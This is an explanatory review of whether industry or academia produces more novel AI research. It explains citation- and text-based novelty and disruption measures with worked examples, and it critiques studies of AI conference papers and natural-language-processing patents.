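# Whether industry or academia produces more novel AI research: the evidence from papers and patents

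## The competing claims and the records used to test them

Artificial intelligence (AI) research comes mainly from academia and industry. Academia means universities and, in most studies of the subject, other research-oriented institutions such as hospitals. Industry means companies, including their research laboratories. Many papers come from mixed teams, which have authors from both. Scholars who study science itself disagree about which sector produces the more novel AI research, where novelty means how unusual a work's combination of ideas is when it appears. Some hold that universities supply most of the new ideas and companies develop them, while others hold that the breakthroughs now come from companies.

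Both academia and industry have produced novel AI research. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, trace backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to university researchers, and the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures to a group at Stanford. They credit companies with ResNet (Microsoft), the Transformer (Google) and the GPT models (OpenAI). But a list like this depends on who draws it up, and it leaves out the thousands of papers that never became famous. Researchers have therefore turned to large databases of papers and patents. Much of the difficulty in using these databases comes from what they record and how a study sorts the people in them.

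### Where the two claims come from

*Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) describes two opposing views. It cites *Bridging Academia and Industry* (Bikard and Marx, 2019) for the view that academia contributes the novel ideas while industry adopts and refines them, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Dwivedi, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) for the view that company researchers are more likely to drive new AI technologies. Both cited works support these views less strongly than the citations suggest.

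Bikard and Marx traced citations from company patents to about 10 million academic journal articles to see which academic discoveries firms build on. They compared articles from "hubs", places where companies do a large share of their patenting in the relevant technical field, with articles from elsewhere. Only 3.8 percent of the articles came from hubs, but within five years these received on average 4.6 times as many citations from company patents as the others. Part of the gap arose because hub articles were of higher quality and more applied. After adjusting for both differences, Bikard and Marx still found that hub articles received 112 percent more citations.

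That finding concerns geography and attention. The sample covers science in general, and Bikard and Marx excluded company papers, so it cannot be used to compare the novelty of industry and academic research. They mention the idea that universities discover and firms exploit only as background, a "division of innovative labor" that earlier writers had described. The evidence for that idea includes a study by Arora and colleagues of 4,608 listed US companies, whose average yearly number of scientific articles fell by 20 percent per decade between 1980 and 2006. A count of articles cannot show whether a company that publishes less is discovering less or may only be disclosing less.

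The source cited for the opposing view is an opinion paper by Dwivedi and colleagues, which collects expert contributions from a June 2019 workshop at Swansea University on what AI might mean for business, government and science. As Liang and colleagues report the argument, industry researchers are more likely to push new AI techniques because investment is accumulating in the area. This is a plausible cause, but it is an expert judgement, not a measurement of what each sector produced. Later papers cite the work as 2021, the year of the journal issue, but it was online in August 2019, before GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so it is not a response to either.

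### Why either sector might be more novel

The better arguments for each view come from how the two sectors reward people. *Twins or Strangers?* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2010) sets out the conventional account. Basic research, which aims at knowledge for its own sake, usually has little commercial value, so a market left alone pays for too little of it. Universities address this by rewarding scientists partly with recognition. Scientists can earn recognition from their peers only by making results public, and most of the credit goes to whoever is first, so they have a reason to do something new and publish it quickly. Academic scientists also choose their own problems, and they accept lower pay for that freedom, which makes exploratory research relatively cheap at universities.

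According to the same account, companies want knowledge they can sell. They give their scientists more direction and more money, and they protect results through secrecy or patents. Their research could still be as novel as academic research, since a company can profit a great deal from a technique its rivals lack. Companies may also be better equipped to try new things. Sauermann and Stephan mention an earlier survey in which doctoral students associated industrial research with better access to cutting-edge equipment and resources. In AI, these are mainly computing power and data.

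Sauermann and Stephan then checked the account against a 2003 US survey that asked scientists in both sectors the same questions. Their sample held 5,018 life and physical scientists with doctorates, 1,831 in companies and 3,187 in academia. The two groups differed most in the kind of work they did. Basic research was the main work of 70 percent of the academics and 6 percent of the company scientists. The groups were closer on freedom, with about 78 percent of academics and 51 percent of company scientists very satisfied with their independence. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of freedom, however, because fewer company scientists thought independence was very important (61 percent, compared with 81 percent of academics). Over five years, 92 percent of academics and 62 percent of company scientists had published at least one article, while 16 percent of academics and 50 percent of company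 scientists had applied for a patent.

So the stereotypes exaggerate, and academic freedom has limits as well. Funding agencies have their own agendas and look at a researcher's record in an area before paying for more work there, which makes it harder to change subject. None of these figures measures novelty in AI, because the survey is old, its respondents were not AI researchers, and basic research can be quite conventional. But Sauermann and Stephan found only a weak relation between the kind of research people did and whether they published or patented it, so in AI too, patents and papers are poor evidence of whether the work behind them was applied or basic.

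AI companies have often published their novel ideas, although the conventional view is that a company should keep such ideas secret. Google published BERT, an influential language model, and companies present their work at the same open conferences as universities. Zhao and colleagues call this a paradox and offer commercial reasons for it. Outside developers who adopt a company's software help to maintain it, customers pay for technical services built around it, and collaboration gives the company access to other people's knowledge. This openness makes the two sectors easier to compare, because their papers go through the same review and can be scored with the same measure. However, the comparison covers only the research that companies chose to release.

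### What the databases hold

A paper is a written report of research, usually reviewed by other researchers before publication. In most sciences the journal article is the authoritative version, but Liang and colleagues note that AI researchers most commonly publish at conferences. The main conferences review full papers to a fixed deadline and publish them in their proceedings, which suits a field whose methods go out of date quickly. A study confined to journals would miss much AI research. This is one more reason to treat Bikard and Marx's findings with caution, since their sample consisted of journal articles.

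Microsoft Academic Graph, one of three sources of papers that recur in this literature, is a very large catalogue that lists each paper's authors, their affiliations, the place of publication and the works it cites. Liang and colleagues took a copy in late 2021. To pick out the AI papers, they used a website that lists submission deadlines for popular AI conferences, and analysed papers from those conferences between 1995 and 2020. This definition of AI research is practical but a little crude, because it would exclude a new method that first appeared in a medical journal.

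OpenAlex is a similar catalogue that also labels institutions by type, such as education, company, healthcare or government, following a public list called the Research Organization Registry. The ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is much narrower but provides full papers. It specialises in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Zhao and colleagues took 17,783 full papers from three of its conferences, covering 2000 to 2022, and filled in missing affiliations from OpenAlex and by hand. They needed the full text because their novelty measure, unlike those based only on citations, depends on the methods, tools, datasets and metrics that a paper mentions.

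A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in return for a public description. Patent offices require an invention to be new, but every valid patent meets this legal threshold, so it doesn't show which patents are more unusual than others. The wording is also a problem because applicants write their claims, which define what they own, in deliberately general terms to get broader protection.

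Patent offices classify inventions by subject, though which of their codes count as AI is disputed. Zhao and colleagues found US patents in their field using the code G06F40, which covers the handling of natural language data. One invention can lead to several filings, and those that go back to the same original application form a patent family. Zhao and colleagues merged each family to avoid counting an invention more than once, and dropped filings that had failed or lapsed. This left 25,305 patents with application dates from 2000 to 2022. The data for 2022 are incomplete because US applications normally stay unpublished for 18 months.

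The two collections look very different once sorted by sector:

| Sector | Papers | Share | Patents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia only | 11,965 | 67.3% | 470 | 1.9% |
| Industry only | 1,409 | 7.9% | 21,669 | 85.6% |
| Mixed | 3,652 | 20.5% | 71 | 0.3% |
| Individuals | 0 | 0% | 2,932 | 11.6% |
| Other | 757 | 4.3% | 163 | 0.6% |

Companies wrote or co-wrote more than a quarter of the papers, although they are said to prefer secrecy. Universities appear on very few of the patents, so any statement about academic patents in this field is based on a few hundred documents.

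### Sorting people into sectors

Every comparison between academia and industry depends on a rule for assigning authors, and the rules differ. Zhao and colleagues classified each author by the first institution listed, counting companies as industry and educational and healthcare institutions as academia. They labeled a paper academic if all its authors were academic, industry if all were from companies, and mixed if it had both. Liang and colleagues used the same three groups, but they identified companies by matching affiliations against the Research Organization Registry and academics by searching for words such as "university" and "college". Bikard and Marx looked only at the corresponding author. A paper with an academic corresponding author counted as academic in their data even if a co-author worked for a company, as happened in about 9 percent of cases.

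Most authors have one employer and are easy to classify. Someone with two, such as a professor who spends part of the week at a company and lists both institutions, is harder. Suppose she writes one paper with two company engineers and another with her doctoral student, who belongs only to the university. The table shows how each paper is classified if the professor's sector is that of her first-listed affiliation, and if any academic affiliation makes her an academic.

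| Authors | First-listed affiliation | Any academic affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Professor (company listed first) and two engineers | Industry | Mixed |
| Professor (university listed first) and two engineers | Mixed | Mixed |
| Professor (company listed first) and doctoral student | Mixed | Academia |

The research is the same in every column. Under the first-listed rule, a researcher with two employers can change a paper's category by listing them in a different order.

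It is hard to say which rule is right, because the professor may have had the idea at the university and tested it on the company's computers. But a study can check whether the choice affects its results. Liang and colleagues did this for one part of their analysis, in which they divided mixed teams according to whether the first and last authors were academic or industrial. They treated people with both affiliations as academics. This affected 1,277 of 29,131 cases, about 4 percent, and leaving those cases out gave consistent results. The check supports their division of mixed teams, but it does not test the main comparison between purely academic and purely industrial teams. In that comparison, reclassifying papers affects the smaller group more. In the language-processing collection, moving 100 papers out of the industry category would remove 7 percent of it, while 100 papers are less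 than 1 percent of the academic category.

Patents follow a different rule, based on who applies for them. Zhao and colleagues classified applicants largely by keywords, with "univer" indicating academia and "inc" or "ltd" indicating industry, and then reviewed the results by hand. If a professor helps invent something but only a company applies for the patent, it counts as industry. A patent counts as mixed only if a university and a company apply together. Some of the gap between 3,652 mixed papers and 71 mixed patents must come from this difference in definition, but the counts alone don't show how much.

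### Four questions inside one word

The word "breakthrough" could be read in at least four ways, and no database can settle which is meant. Liang and colleagues paraphrase the 2019 opinion paper as a claim about pushing new AI techniques. Zhao and colleagues describe the claim in their introduction as being about driving new AI technologies, and in their abstract they write of driving breakthroughs.

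The claim that one sector produces more novel AI research could refer to the amount of work, which researchers measure by counting papers or patents. It could also refer to how unusual the work is, which requires a novelty measure that compares each work with earlier ones. Others may mean influence, which depends on how other people respond to the work and which most studies measure by citations. The claim could also mean that a sector's systems perform better than earlier ones, which researchers judge by test results and curated lists of leading models.

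Novelty and influence need not go together. Liang and colleagues' example of highly unusual work is a workshop paper that combined Bayesian statistics with neural networks to interpret chest X-rays. Their example of influential work is the paper that introduced Adam, now one of the most common procedures for adjusting a network during training. A useful tool like Adam can spread widely without combining ideas in an unusual way, and an unusual combination may interest very few people. Liang and colleagues found that academic teams published more and scored higher on novelty, while company teams were more often highly cited and had produced more of the recent leading models, so the two camps may both be right about different questions.

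The question of which sector produces more unusual work can refer to the total or the rate. A work is highly novel here if it falls in the top tenth for its type and year on some novelty measure. As an illustration, if 5 percent of the academic papers in the table of sectors and 20 percent of the industry papers were highly novel, an industry paper would be four times as likely to be highly novel as an academic one. Academia would still have produced about 600 such papers and industry about 280, because academia wrote more than eight times as many papers.

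## How novelty and disruption are calculated

Which works rank in that top tenth depends on how researchers score them. Most novelty measures treat new research as a combination of existing elements, such as cited journals or technical terms. They differ in which elements they use and in what makes a combination unusual. The disruption index depends on how later authors cite a paper. Researchers can therefore score a paper's novelty at about the time it comes out, but they have to wait years for enough citations to score its disruption.

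### Unusual pairs of cited venues

Uzzi and colleagues (2013) introduced the atypicality score in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*. They treated each journal as a body of knowledge and a paper that cites two journals as combining them. They counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in the reference lists of all papers from the same year. Two very popular journals will often appear together by chance, so the raw count alone doesn't show whether a pair is unusual.

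They therefore had a computer shuffle the citation links among 17.9 million papers. Each paper kept the same number of references and the same number of citations, but the links now ran between random papers. Counting the pairs again gave them the number to expect by chance. Several shuffles produce an average, which is the expected count, and a standard deviation, which is how much the count typically varies from one shuffle to the next. Each pair then gets a z-score:

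z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

If two venues appear together 5 times, and the shuffles average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, then z = (5 − 20) / 5 = −3. A negative score means the pair appears less often than expected by chance. In 1980, for instance, the journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

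A paper has a z-score for every pair in its reference list, and Uzzi and colleagues reduced these scores to two numbers. They used the tenth percentile to measure novelty and the median to measure conventionality. Suppose a paper's ten pairs score −3, 2, 8, 15, 22, 30, 41, 55, 70 and 90. The lowest tenth is −3, so the paper contains an unusual pairing. The median is 26, halfway between the two middle scores of 22 and 30, so most of its other pairings are ordinary.

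On this scale, a lower number means more novelty. Liang and colleagues reversed the sign when they applied the score to AI papers, so a higher number means more novelty in their results. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) did the same in *Innovation by Displacement*, a study of 41 million papers from all fields.

A paper can be both novel and conventional by this measure, and such papers were the most likely to be highly cited. Uzzi and colleagues defined a hit as a paper in the top 5 percent by citations after eight years. Among papers with both a highly conventional median and an unusual tail (a tenth percentile below zero), 9.11 percent were hits. The rate was 5.82 percent for papers with only the conventional median, 5.33 percent for those with only the unusual tail, and 2.05 percent for those with neither.

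Pairs that appear more often can have larger z-scores even when the ratio of actual to expected appearances is the same. A pair that appears 40 times when chance predicts 20 is twice as common as expected, and so is a pair that appears 4,000 times when chance predicts 2,000. But if the standard deviations are about 4.5 and 45, as they would be for simple random counts, the z-scores are about 4.4 and 44. Busy fields therefore produce larger z-scores, which may partly explain why half of all papers from the 1990s had medians above 99.5. It also means that a gap of ten points between two groups has no fixed meaning, so comparing ranks is safer.

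Some atypicality scores also suit AI poorly because the field relies on conferences. Li and colleagues took their scores from *SciSciNet*, an open dataset whose makers calculated them only from citations between journal papers. As a result, the paper that introduced the Transformer, which mostly cites conference proceedings, has no atypicality score in their study. Liang and colleagues describe their pairs as combinations of publishing venues, which can include conferences, so their definition suits AI much better.

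### Combinations that nobody had made before

*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) uses a stricter test, counting a pair of cited journals only if no earlier paper since 1980 had cited both. It weights each new pair by how difficult the two journals are to combine. Two journals are easier to combine if papers already cite each of them alongside the same other journals.

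To measure this, they listed how often each journal had appeared with every other journal over the previous three years. They then compared the two lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common:

difficulty of a new pair = 1 − cosine similarity

novelty of a paper = sum of the difficulties of its new pairs

In the paper's small example, journal 1 has appeared 3, 0 and 5 times with three other journals, and journal 2 has appeared 6, 2 and 3 times with the same three. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 6 + 0 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 33. Treated as vectors, the two lists have lengths of √34 and √49, which multiply to 40.8. The similarity is 33 / 40.8 = 0.81, so the difficulty is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A new pair of journals that had never appeared with any of the same journals would have a difficulty of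 1, and an article that made both new pairs would score 0.19 + 1 = 1.19.

For example, a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann described putting a slicing device inside an electron microscope to map brain tissue. It cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, and each joined *Nature Materials* to a journal in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. The paper's total novelty score of 5.79 put it in the top 1 percent of its field.

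Wang and colleagues analysed 661,643 papers from 2001, and 89 percent scored zero because they made no new combination. This makes the measure better at finding a few extreme papers than at ranking ordinary ones. A new combination also counted only if at least one paper repeated it in the next three years. This rule excludes accidental combinations, but it makes the novelty score depend slightly on influence.

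The period over which citations are counted can affect how novel papers compare with others. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if it was in the top 1 percent of its subject for novelty, a narrower group than the top tenth that other studies use. Over 15 years, these papers had 57 percent higher odds than non-novel papers of reaching the top 1 percent by citations, but also 15 percent higher odds of finishing in the least cited tenth. In the first two years, they were less likely to be among the most cited, and moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show an advantage. Liang and colleagues counted citations over three and five years, which may be too short to capture the full influence of unusual work, although AI moves faster than most fields.

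### Distances between technical terms

Papers and patents cite different kinds of things, so pairs of venues can't put them on one scale. Zhao and colleagues used the methods, tools, datasets and metrics that each document mentions. They ran every term through SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, which turns it into a list of 768 numbers. Terms with related meanings should get similar lists. The distance between two terms is:

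D = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance between two terms is one minus their similarity, so two terms with a similarity of 0.9 are 0.1 apart. Zhao and colleagues marked the most distant tenth of pairs as novel. A document's entity-distance score is the share of its pairs that are novel. A paper that mentions five terms has 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, so it scores 0.20 if two of those pairs are novel. In their final data, the average score was 0.10 for papers and 0.12 for patents.

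The score depends on software finding the right terms. For patents, about 79 percent of the terms the software picked out were correct, and it found about 83 percent of those it should have found. Since each term forms a pair with every other term in the document, one mistake can affect many pairs.

A more serious limitation is that the score barely accounts for time. The distance between two terms doesn't depend on how often they have already been combined, so a combination that was surprising in 2005 and routine by 2020 would get the same distance in both years. Zhao and colleagues ranked each year's works separately, but that only changes the cut-off. The score is better evidence that a document combines dissimilar things than that it is the first to combine them.

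### New words and phrases in patents

Researchers who study patents have often relied on subject codes or on the earlier patents that an applicant cites. Zhao and colleagues object that the codes are too broad, and that citations describe existing technology instead of the invention itself. Arts, Hou and Gomez (2021) looked at the wording of the patents themselves. As Zhao and colleagues describe the method, it takes keywords from a patent's title and abstract, counts the new phrases among them, and tracks their reuse:

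new phrases = number of phrases in the patent that appear in no earlier patent

Suppose a patent's abstract contains two new phrases, "sparse attention cache" and "cache eviction head", meaning that no earlier patent uses them. If 15 later patents use "sparse attention cache", that is evidence that the phrase named something useful.

Unlike the measures based on combinations, this one can detect a new component as well as a new combination. But it can be wrong when a lawyer coins a name for something familiar or an engineer describes a real advance in old vocabulary. Checking whether others reuse a new term helps filter out empty names, but reuse is a form of influence, so it's best to report the counts of new terms and reused new terms separately.

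### The disruption index

Funk and Owen-Smith devised the disruption index for patents in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* (2017), and other researchers later adapted it to papers. The reasoning is that when a new method replaces an old one, authors cite the new method and stop citing the old one. To calculate the index for a paper, researchers collect all the later works that cite the paper or anything in its reference list. They then count three groups:

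- A: works that cite the paper but none of its references
- B: works that cite the paper and at least one of its references
- C: works that cite at least one of its references but not the paper

disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

If the three groups contain 6, 2 and 4 works, the score is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 4) = 4 / 12 = 0.33. It would be 1 if every work were in group A and −1 if every work were in group B.

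Group C has a large effect on the score. If the same paper had cited something famous, so that 400 later works cited its references but not the paper itself, the score would be 4 / 408, or about 0.01. Most real scores are close to zero for this reason. In Li and colleagues' data, a score above 0.02 put a paper in the top 5 percent, and one above 0.3 put it in the top 1 percent.

Li and colleagues point out that a paper's most popular reference usually has far more citations than the rest, so the index mainly reflects whether the paper displaced that one work. An AI paper that cites the Adam training procedure, as many do, is therefore likely to score close to zero even if it displaces a less famous method. Papers that use popular tools for a new purpose tend to get low scores for the same reason.

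The opposite error can occur when a database has no references for a paper. Groups B and C are then empty, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Anyone who applies the index to AI conference papers should check for missing references, because they would make ordinary papers look highly disruptive.

### Why a sector can lead on one score and trail on the other

Li and colleagues found a negative correlation between atypicality and disruption across 40,935,251 papers, meaning that papers with more unusual references tended to be less disruptive. The pattern held when they split the papers by broad field, period, team size and number of citations.

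They explain this by the purpose of each kind of paper. A new idea replaces an old one by doing the same job better, so it usually stays on the same topic and cites the standard works. A paper that joins two distant ideas seldom does the same job as either of them. They compare it to a microwave oven with a built-in television, which would be novel but would replace neither appliance. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation cited the leading logicians of its day and scored low for atypicality (−13.75, on the reversed scale where higher means more novel) but high for disruption (0.71). Latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding topics in collections of text, similarly scored −24.37 for atypicality and 0.42 for disruption.

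The correlation may only show that some researchers prefer unusual references while others prefer overturning earlier work. To test this, Li and colleagues found 2,461 papers that existed in two versions, such as a conference paper and a longer journal article, on average 2.5 years apart. When a paper's atypicality rose between versions, its disruption tended to fall slightly, by about 0.009 for a ten-point rise in atypicality.

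This test keeps the authors and the basic idea the same, but the reference list can change a lot. Papers often became more novel because their authors added references. In one pair, the conference version had 11 references and the journal version had 47. Later works are more likely to cite something on a longer list, which moves some works from group A to group B and makes group C bigger. Disruption could then fall even if the extra references had nothing to do with novelty.

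Li and colleagues also found a negative correlation between disruption and a different measure of novelty, the largest distance in meaning between the fields that a paper cites. But that distance also tends to grow with the length of the reference list, so some of the correlation may come from how the scores are calculated rather than from a real conflict between combining ideas and replacing them.

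Neither score can substitute for the other in a comparison of sectors, and that matters more than the cause. A paper that applies a familiar neural network to X-rays and cites both medical and machine-learning venues could score high on novelty but low on disruption, if later papers mostly cite it together with the paper that introduced the network. The reverse could happen to a paper that offers a faster replacement for the network and cites only machine-learning venues, if later papers cite it without citing the original.

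| Invented paper | Tenth-percentile z (lower is more novel) | Group A | Group B | Group C | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar network applied to X-rays | −3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | −0.33 |
| Faster replacement for the network | 15 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |

If universities mostly wrote papers like the X-ray one and companies mostly wrote papers like the replacement, universities would lead on novelty and companies on disruption. Liang and colleagues found a split in this direction among AI papers. But a sector could score high on both, because the correlation between novelty and disruption is only a tendency. Watts and Strogatz's 1998 paper on "small-world" networks did, with 46.09 for atypicality and 0.53 for disruption.

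Scores also depend on the type of contribution. Li and colleagues used a language model to sort 48,626 highly cited papers into theories and methods. Theories were more novel on average, while methods were more disruptive, scoring 0.032 compared with 0.013 for theories. A sector that publishes mainly new methods could therefore score well on disruption and poorly on atypicality, even if its methods were no better than those from other sectors.

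### Tests and criticisms of the measures

In *New and atypical combinations* (2020), Fontana, Iori and colleagues tested the two measures based on cited journals, using papers connected with Nobel Prizes and milestone papers in physics, among other evidence. They found a fault in each measure. Atypicality overlaps with interdisciplinarity, the mixing of academic fields, and counting first-time combinations hardly distinguishes novel articles from the rest. They concluded that policy evidence from these measures needs reassessment. *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* (2015) had already treated unusual journal pairs as a type of interdisciplinarity.

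This criticism could affect the comparison between academia and industry. Universities have medical schools, law faculties and biology departments, and a researcher who uses a standard AI method in one of them will cite venues that rarely appear together. The paper may be valuable, but its high score would partly reflect that universities cover more subjects than most companies do.

Uzzi and colleagues found that only 40.1 percent of journal pairs from different disciplines scored below zero in the 1990s, so most such pairs were not unusual. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 8 percent of cross-disciplinary pairs were new, but that about 96 percent of new pairs crossed disciplines. Mixing fields is therefore not enough to earn a high score on Wang's measure, but it is almost required, so new ideas that stay within machine learning will mostly score low.

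The disruption index has a different problem, citation inflation, which Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli raised in 2024. Reference lists have grown longer over the years. Take the paper with 6, 2 and 4 works in its three groups, and suppose later authors cite more works. Two of the six works in group A now also cite one of the paper's references, and four more works join group C. The score drops from 0.33 to (4 − 4) / (4 + 4 + 8) = 0, although the paper is the same.

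Much of the argument is about whether science as a whole has become less disruptive. In a later study of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, Petersen and colleagues concluded that the trend was "at the level of noise" once they allowed for such changes. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), who are not neutral because they include Funk, reply in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, an inventory of 105 studies. They note that the steepest decline came before 1995, and that Petersen and colleagues left out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed disruptive work.

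In another critique, Holst and colleagues attribute the decline to papers with no recorded references, which automatically score 1. According to Wu and colleagues, Park and colleagues still found a substantial decline when they used the critics' own data and model. Wu and colleagues also list studies that found a decline without using citations, including one based on the text of US patents.

These replies make it more likely that the decline is real. They help less in judging whether the index is accurate for a particular paper or fair to both sectors. Comparing papers from the same year removes most of the citation inflation, because the papers that cite them have similarly long reference lists. Bias would remain if companies and universities worked in subfields with different citation habits, or if one sector wrote longer reference lists.

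Li and colleagues also compared the scores with expert opinion, using a 2019 survey in which 20 scientists from nine disciplines named 190 papers, some as disruptive and others as developing existing ideas. The disruptive papers averaged 0.21 on the index and the others −0.011. A randomly chosen disruptive paper would score higher than a randomly chosen paper from the other group about 83 percent of the time.

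That is good agreement, but the survey gave the scientists a definition of "disruptive" and an example. Li and colleagues then used the ten papers that the scientists most often named as disruptive to conclude that disruption predicts breakthroughs better than novelty does. This comparison favored the disruption index because the papers had been chosen for being disruptive.

A fairer test used landmark papers that the editors of *Nature* had picked for the journal's 150th anniversary, nine of which Li and colleagues could match. All nine scored above zero for disruption, from 0.08 to 0.96, but five scored below zero for atypicality, meaning their references were conventional. Because every paper on the list was a success, the test can't show how many forgotten papers also have high scores.

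Atypicality may still be a reasonable measure of novelty. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, used it partly because earlier work had found that it agrees with qualitative evaluations of novelty. Its poor results on Nobel and landmark papers are consistent with this, because experts chose those papers for their importance. Experts can also recognise novelty and dislike it. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Boudreau and colleagues in which evaluators gave lower marks to medical research proposals with more new combinations of subject terms. A proper test would ask experts to rate how unusual a work is rather than how good it is.

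Nobody has yet checked Zhao and colleagues' entity-distance score against expert assessments of novelty. They acknowledge that they had no "gold standard" set of documents whose novelty experts had already judged. Their score is the one that puts papers and patents on the same scale, so comparing the two depends on a measure of unknown accuracy.

### Statistical terms in the comparisons

Differences in team size and subfield can distort a comparison of average scores between industry and academia. Uzzi and colleagues found an unusual tenth percentile in 49.7 percent of papers with three or more authors and in 36.1 percent of papers with one. In Liang and colleagues' analysis, robotics papers scored about 46 points higher on atypicality than language-processing papers. A company that worked mainly on language processing would therefore look less novel than a university that worked mainly on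 robotics, even if each was typical of its subfield.

Regression with controls estimates the gap between sectors among works that are alike in these other respects:

score = baseline + sector gap + effects of team size, year and other controls + error

The controls can only include what the database records, so differences in talent or ambition may still explain part of the gap between industry and academia. And if companies produce unusual work because they can afford larger teams, controlling for team size removes part of a real advantage from the comparison.

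For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a paper is highly novel, researchers usually report an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 of 100 academic papers and 10 of 100 industry papers are highly novel, the odds are 20/80 = 0.25 and 10/90 = 0.11. The odds ratio is 2.25, although an academic paper is only twice as likely to be highly novel. The odds ratio is closer to the ratio of probabilities when the outcome is rare. Logistic regression, the usual method for such outcomes, gives coefficients that are logarithms of odds ratios. Wang and colleagues' coefficient of 0.451 corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.451 = 1.57, so the 57 percent they report is an increase in odds.

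Averages can also hide differences at the top. Suppose academic and industry papers both average 0.10 on a novelty score, but the academic scores are more spread out, so the top quarter starts at 0.15 for academia and 0.13 for industry. Ordinary regression compares averages and would show no gap. Quantile regression compares the groups at chosen percentiles, and at the 75th it would show an academic lead of 0.02.

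## Citation studies of AI papers

Liang and colleagues found that AI conference papers by academic teams were more unusual, while those by company teams were more highly cited and more disruptive. The findings on novelty and citations are fairly solid, despite several errors in the paper. The evidence on disruption is much weaker, and two students at the University of Hong Kong later found the opposite in a study of nearly 400,000 papers.

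### Company papers attract more citations

Liang and colleagues sorted the conferences into five subfields: computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, data mining and robotics. Academic teams wrote most of the papers, although companies and mixed teams also published more each year. The researchers counted the citations each paper received in its first five years and picked out the most cited tenth of each year's papers.

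Company papers from 2015 were 73.78 percent more likely than academic ones to be in that top tenth. For example, if 9 percent of academic papers were in it, about 16 percent of company papers would be. Papers by mixed teams were even more likely to be in it, and the order was the same in all five subfields. The exact figure for 2015 calls for some caution because the statistical test reported with it probably doesn't test that year on its own. The test covers about 116,500 papers, roughly as many as Liang and colleagues had for all years together.

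Liang and colleagues tested whether companies get more citations simply because they hire researchers who are already famous. They used the h-index, which is 20 for a researcher who has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Company teams were still cited more than academic teams with similar average h-indexes, whether those averages were high, middling or low. The most experienced authors in the two sectors also had similar h-indexes, averaging about 23.

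They then ran a regression on 149,303 papers to predict the logarithm of each paper's citations over three years, controlling for team size, subfield, h-index and years since the authors first published. A similar regression on 204,786 papers predicted the atypicality score, with the sign reversed so that higher means more novel. Each type of team has an intercept, which measures how far its papers are above or below the general level.

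| Team | Citations, no controls | Citations, all controls | Novelty, no controls | Novelty, all controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | −0.225 | −0.170 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Mixed | 0.263 | 0.156 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Industry | 0.038 | 0.014 | −15.6 | −11.5 |

With all controls, the gap in log citations between industry and academia is 0.014 + 0.170 = 0.184. If the logarithms are natural (Liang and colleagues don't specify the base), company papers received about 20 percent more citations than similar academic papers (e^0.184 = 1.20), and mixed papers received about 39 percent more. The company advantage is therefore modest for a typical paper, though it seems larger among the most cited ones. Liang and colleagues write at one point that the advantage of mixed teams disappears once they control for team size and field, but in their table it only shrinks.

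Other studies also find that company papers have more influence. Jee and Sohn (2023), in *Firms' influence on the evolution of published knowledge*, studied AI papers from major conferences and journals. Papers with a company author shaped the later direction of published research more than other papers did, and papers written only by company authors shaped it the most. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a similar advantage for papers funded by the largest technology companies, including papers whose authors may have worked at universities.

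### Academic papers combine more unusual sources

Academia leads on novelty by 26.1 points, and by 21.0 points after controlling for team size, seniority and subfield, so these factors account for only about a fifth of the gap. Liang and colleagues call the controlled differences significant, but they give no standard errors or tests for these intercepts, so it's hard to judge how precise the estimates are.

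The gaps between subfields help to put 21 points in perspective:

| Subfield | Novelty intercept, all controls |
|---|---|
| Robotics | 24.0 |
| Machine learning | 9.2 |
| Data mining | −4.9 |
| Computer vision | −6.3 |
| Natural language processing | −22.1 |

The gap in scores between robotics and language processing is more than twice the gap between academia and industry, so a paper's subfield is a better guide to its score than its sector. For teams of the same size and seniority, the model predicts a score of 9.5 − 22.1 = −12.6 for an academic paper on language processing and −11.5 + 24.0 = 12.5 for a company paper on robotics. Each additional author is associated with a rise of about 2.9 points, so a company team would need about seven more authors than an academic team to close the gap between the sectors.

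Five subfields are also a rather coarse control. The computer vision group includes both general conferences and MICCAI, which specialises in medical images. Some of the academic lead could therefore still come from universities' wider range of subjects. Liang and colleagues didn't test this, but their list of the most atypical papers makes it plausible. Besides the chest X-ray paper, the list includes one each on predicting water flows, recommending crops and legal liability for software.

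### Errors in the novelty analysis

The most confusing problem is the direction of the atypicality score. On the original scale, low scores mean high novelty. Liang and colleagues keep this scale when they rank individual papers, but they reverse the score in their regression and invert the axis in a chart. Elsewhere they write that high atypicality and high conventionality together indicate novelty, although on the original scale low values of both indicate it.

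This affects one of their main results, that the median atypicality of academic papers in 2020 was 2.8 times higher than that of company papers. On the original scale, a higher median would mean that academic papers were less novel. They clearly mean that academic papers were more novel, and the regression and the list of unusual papers both support that reading.

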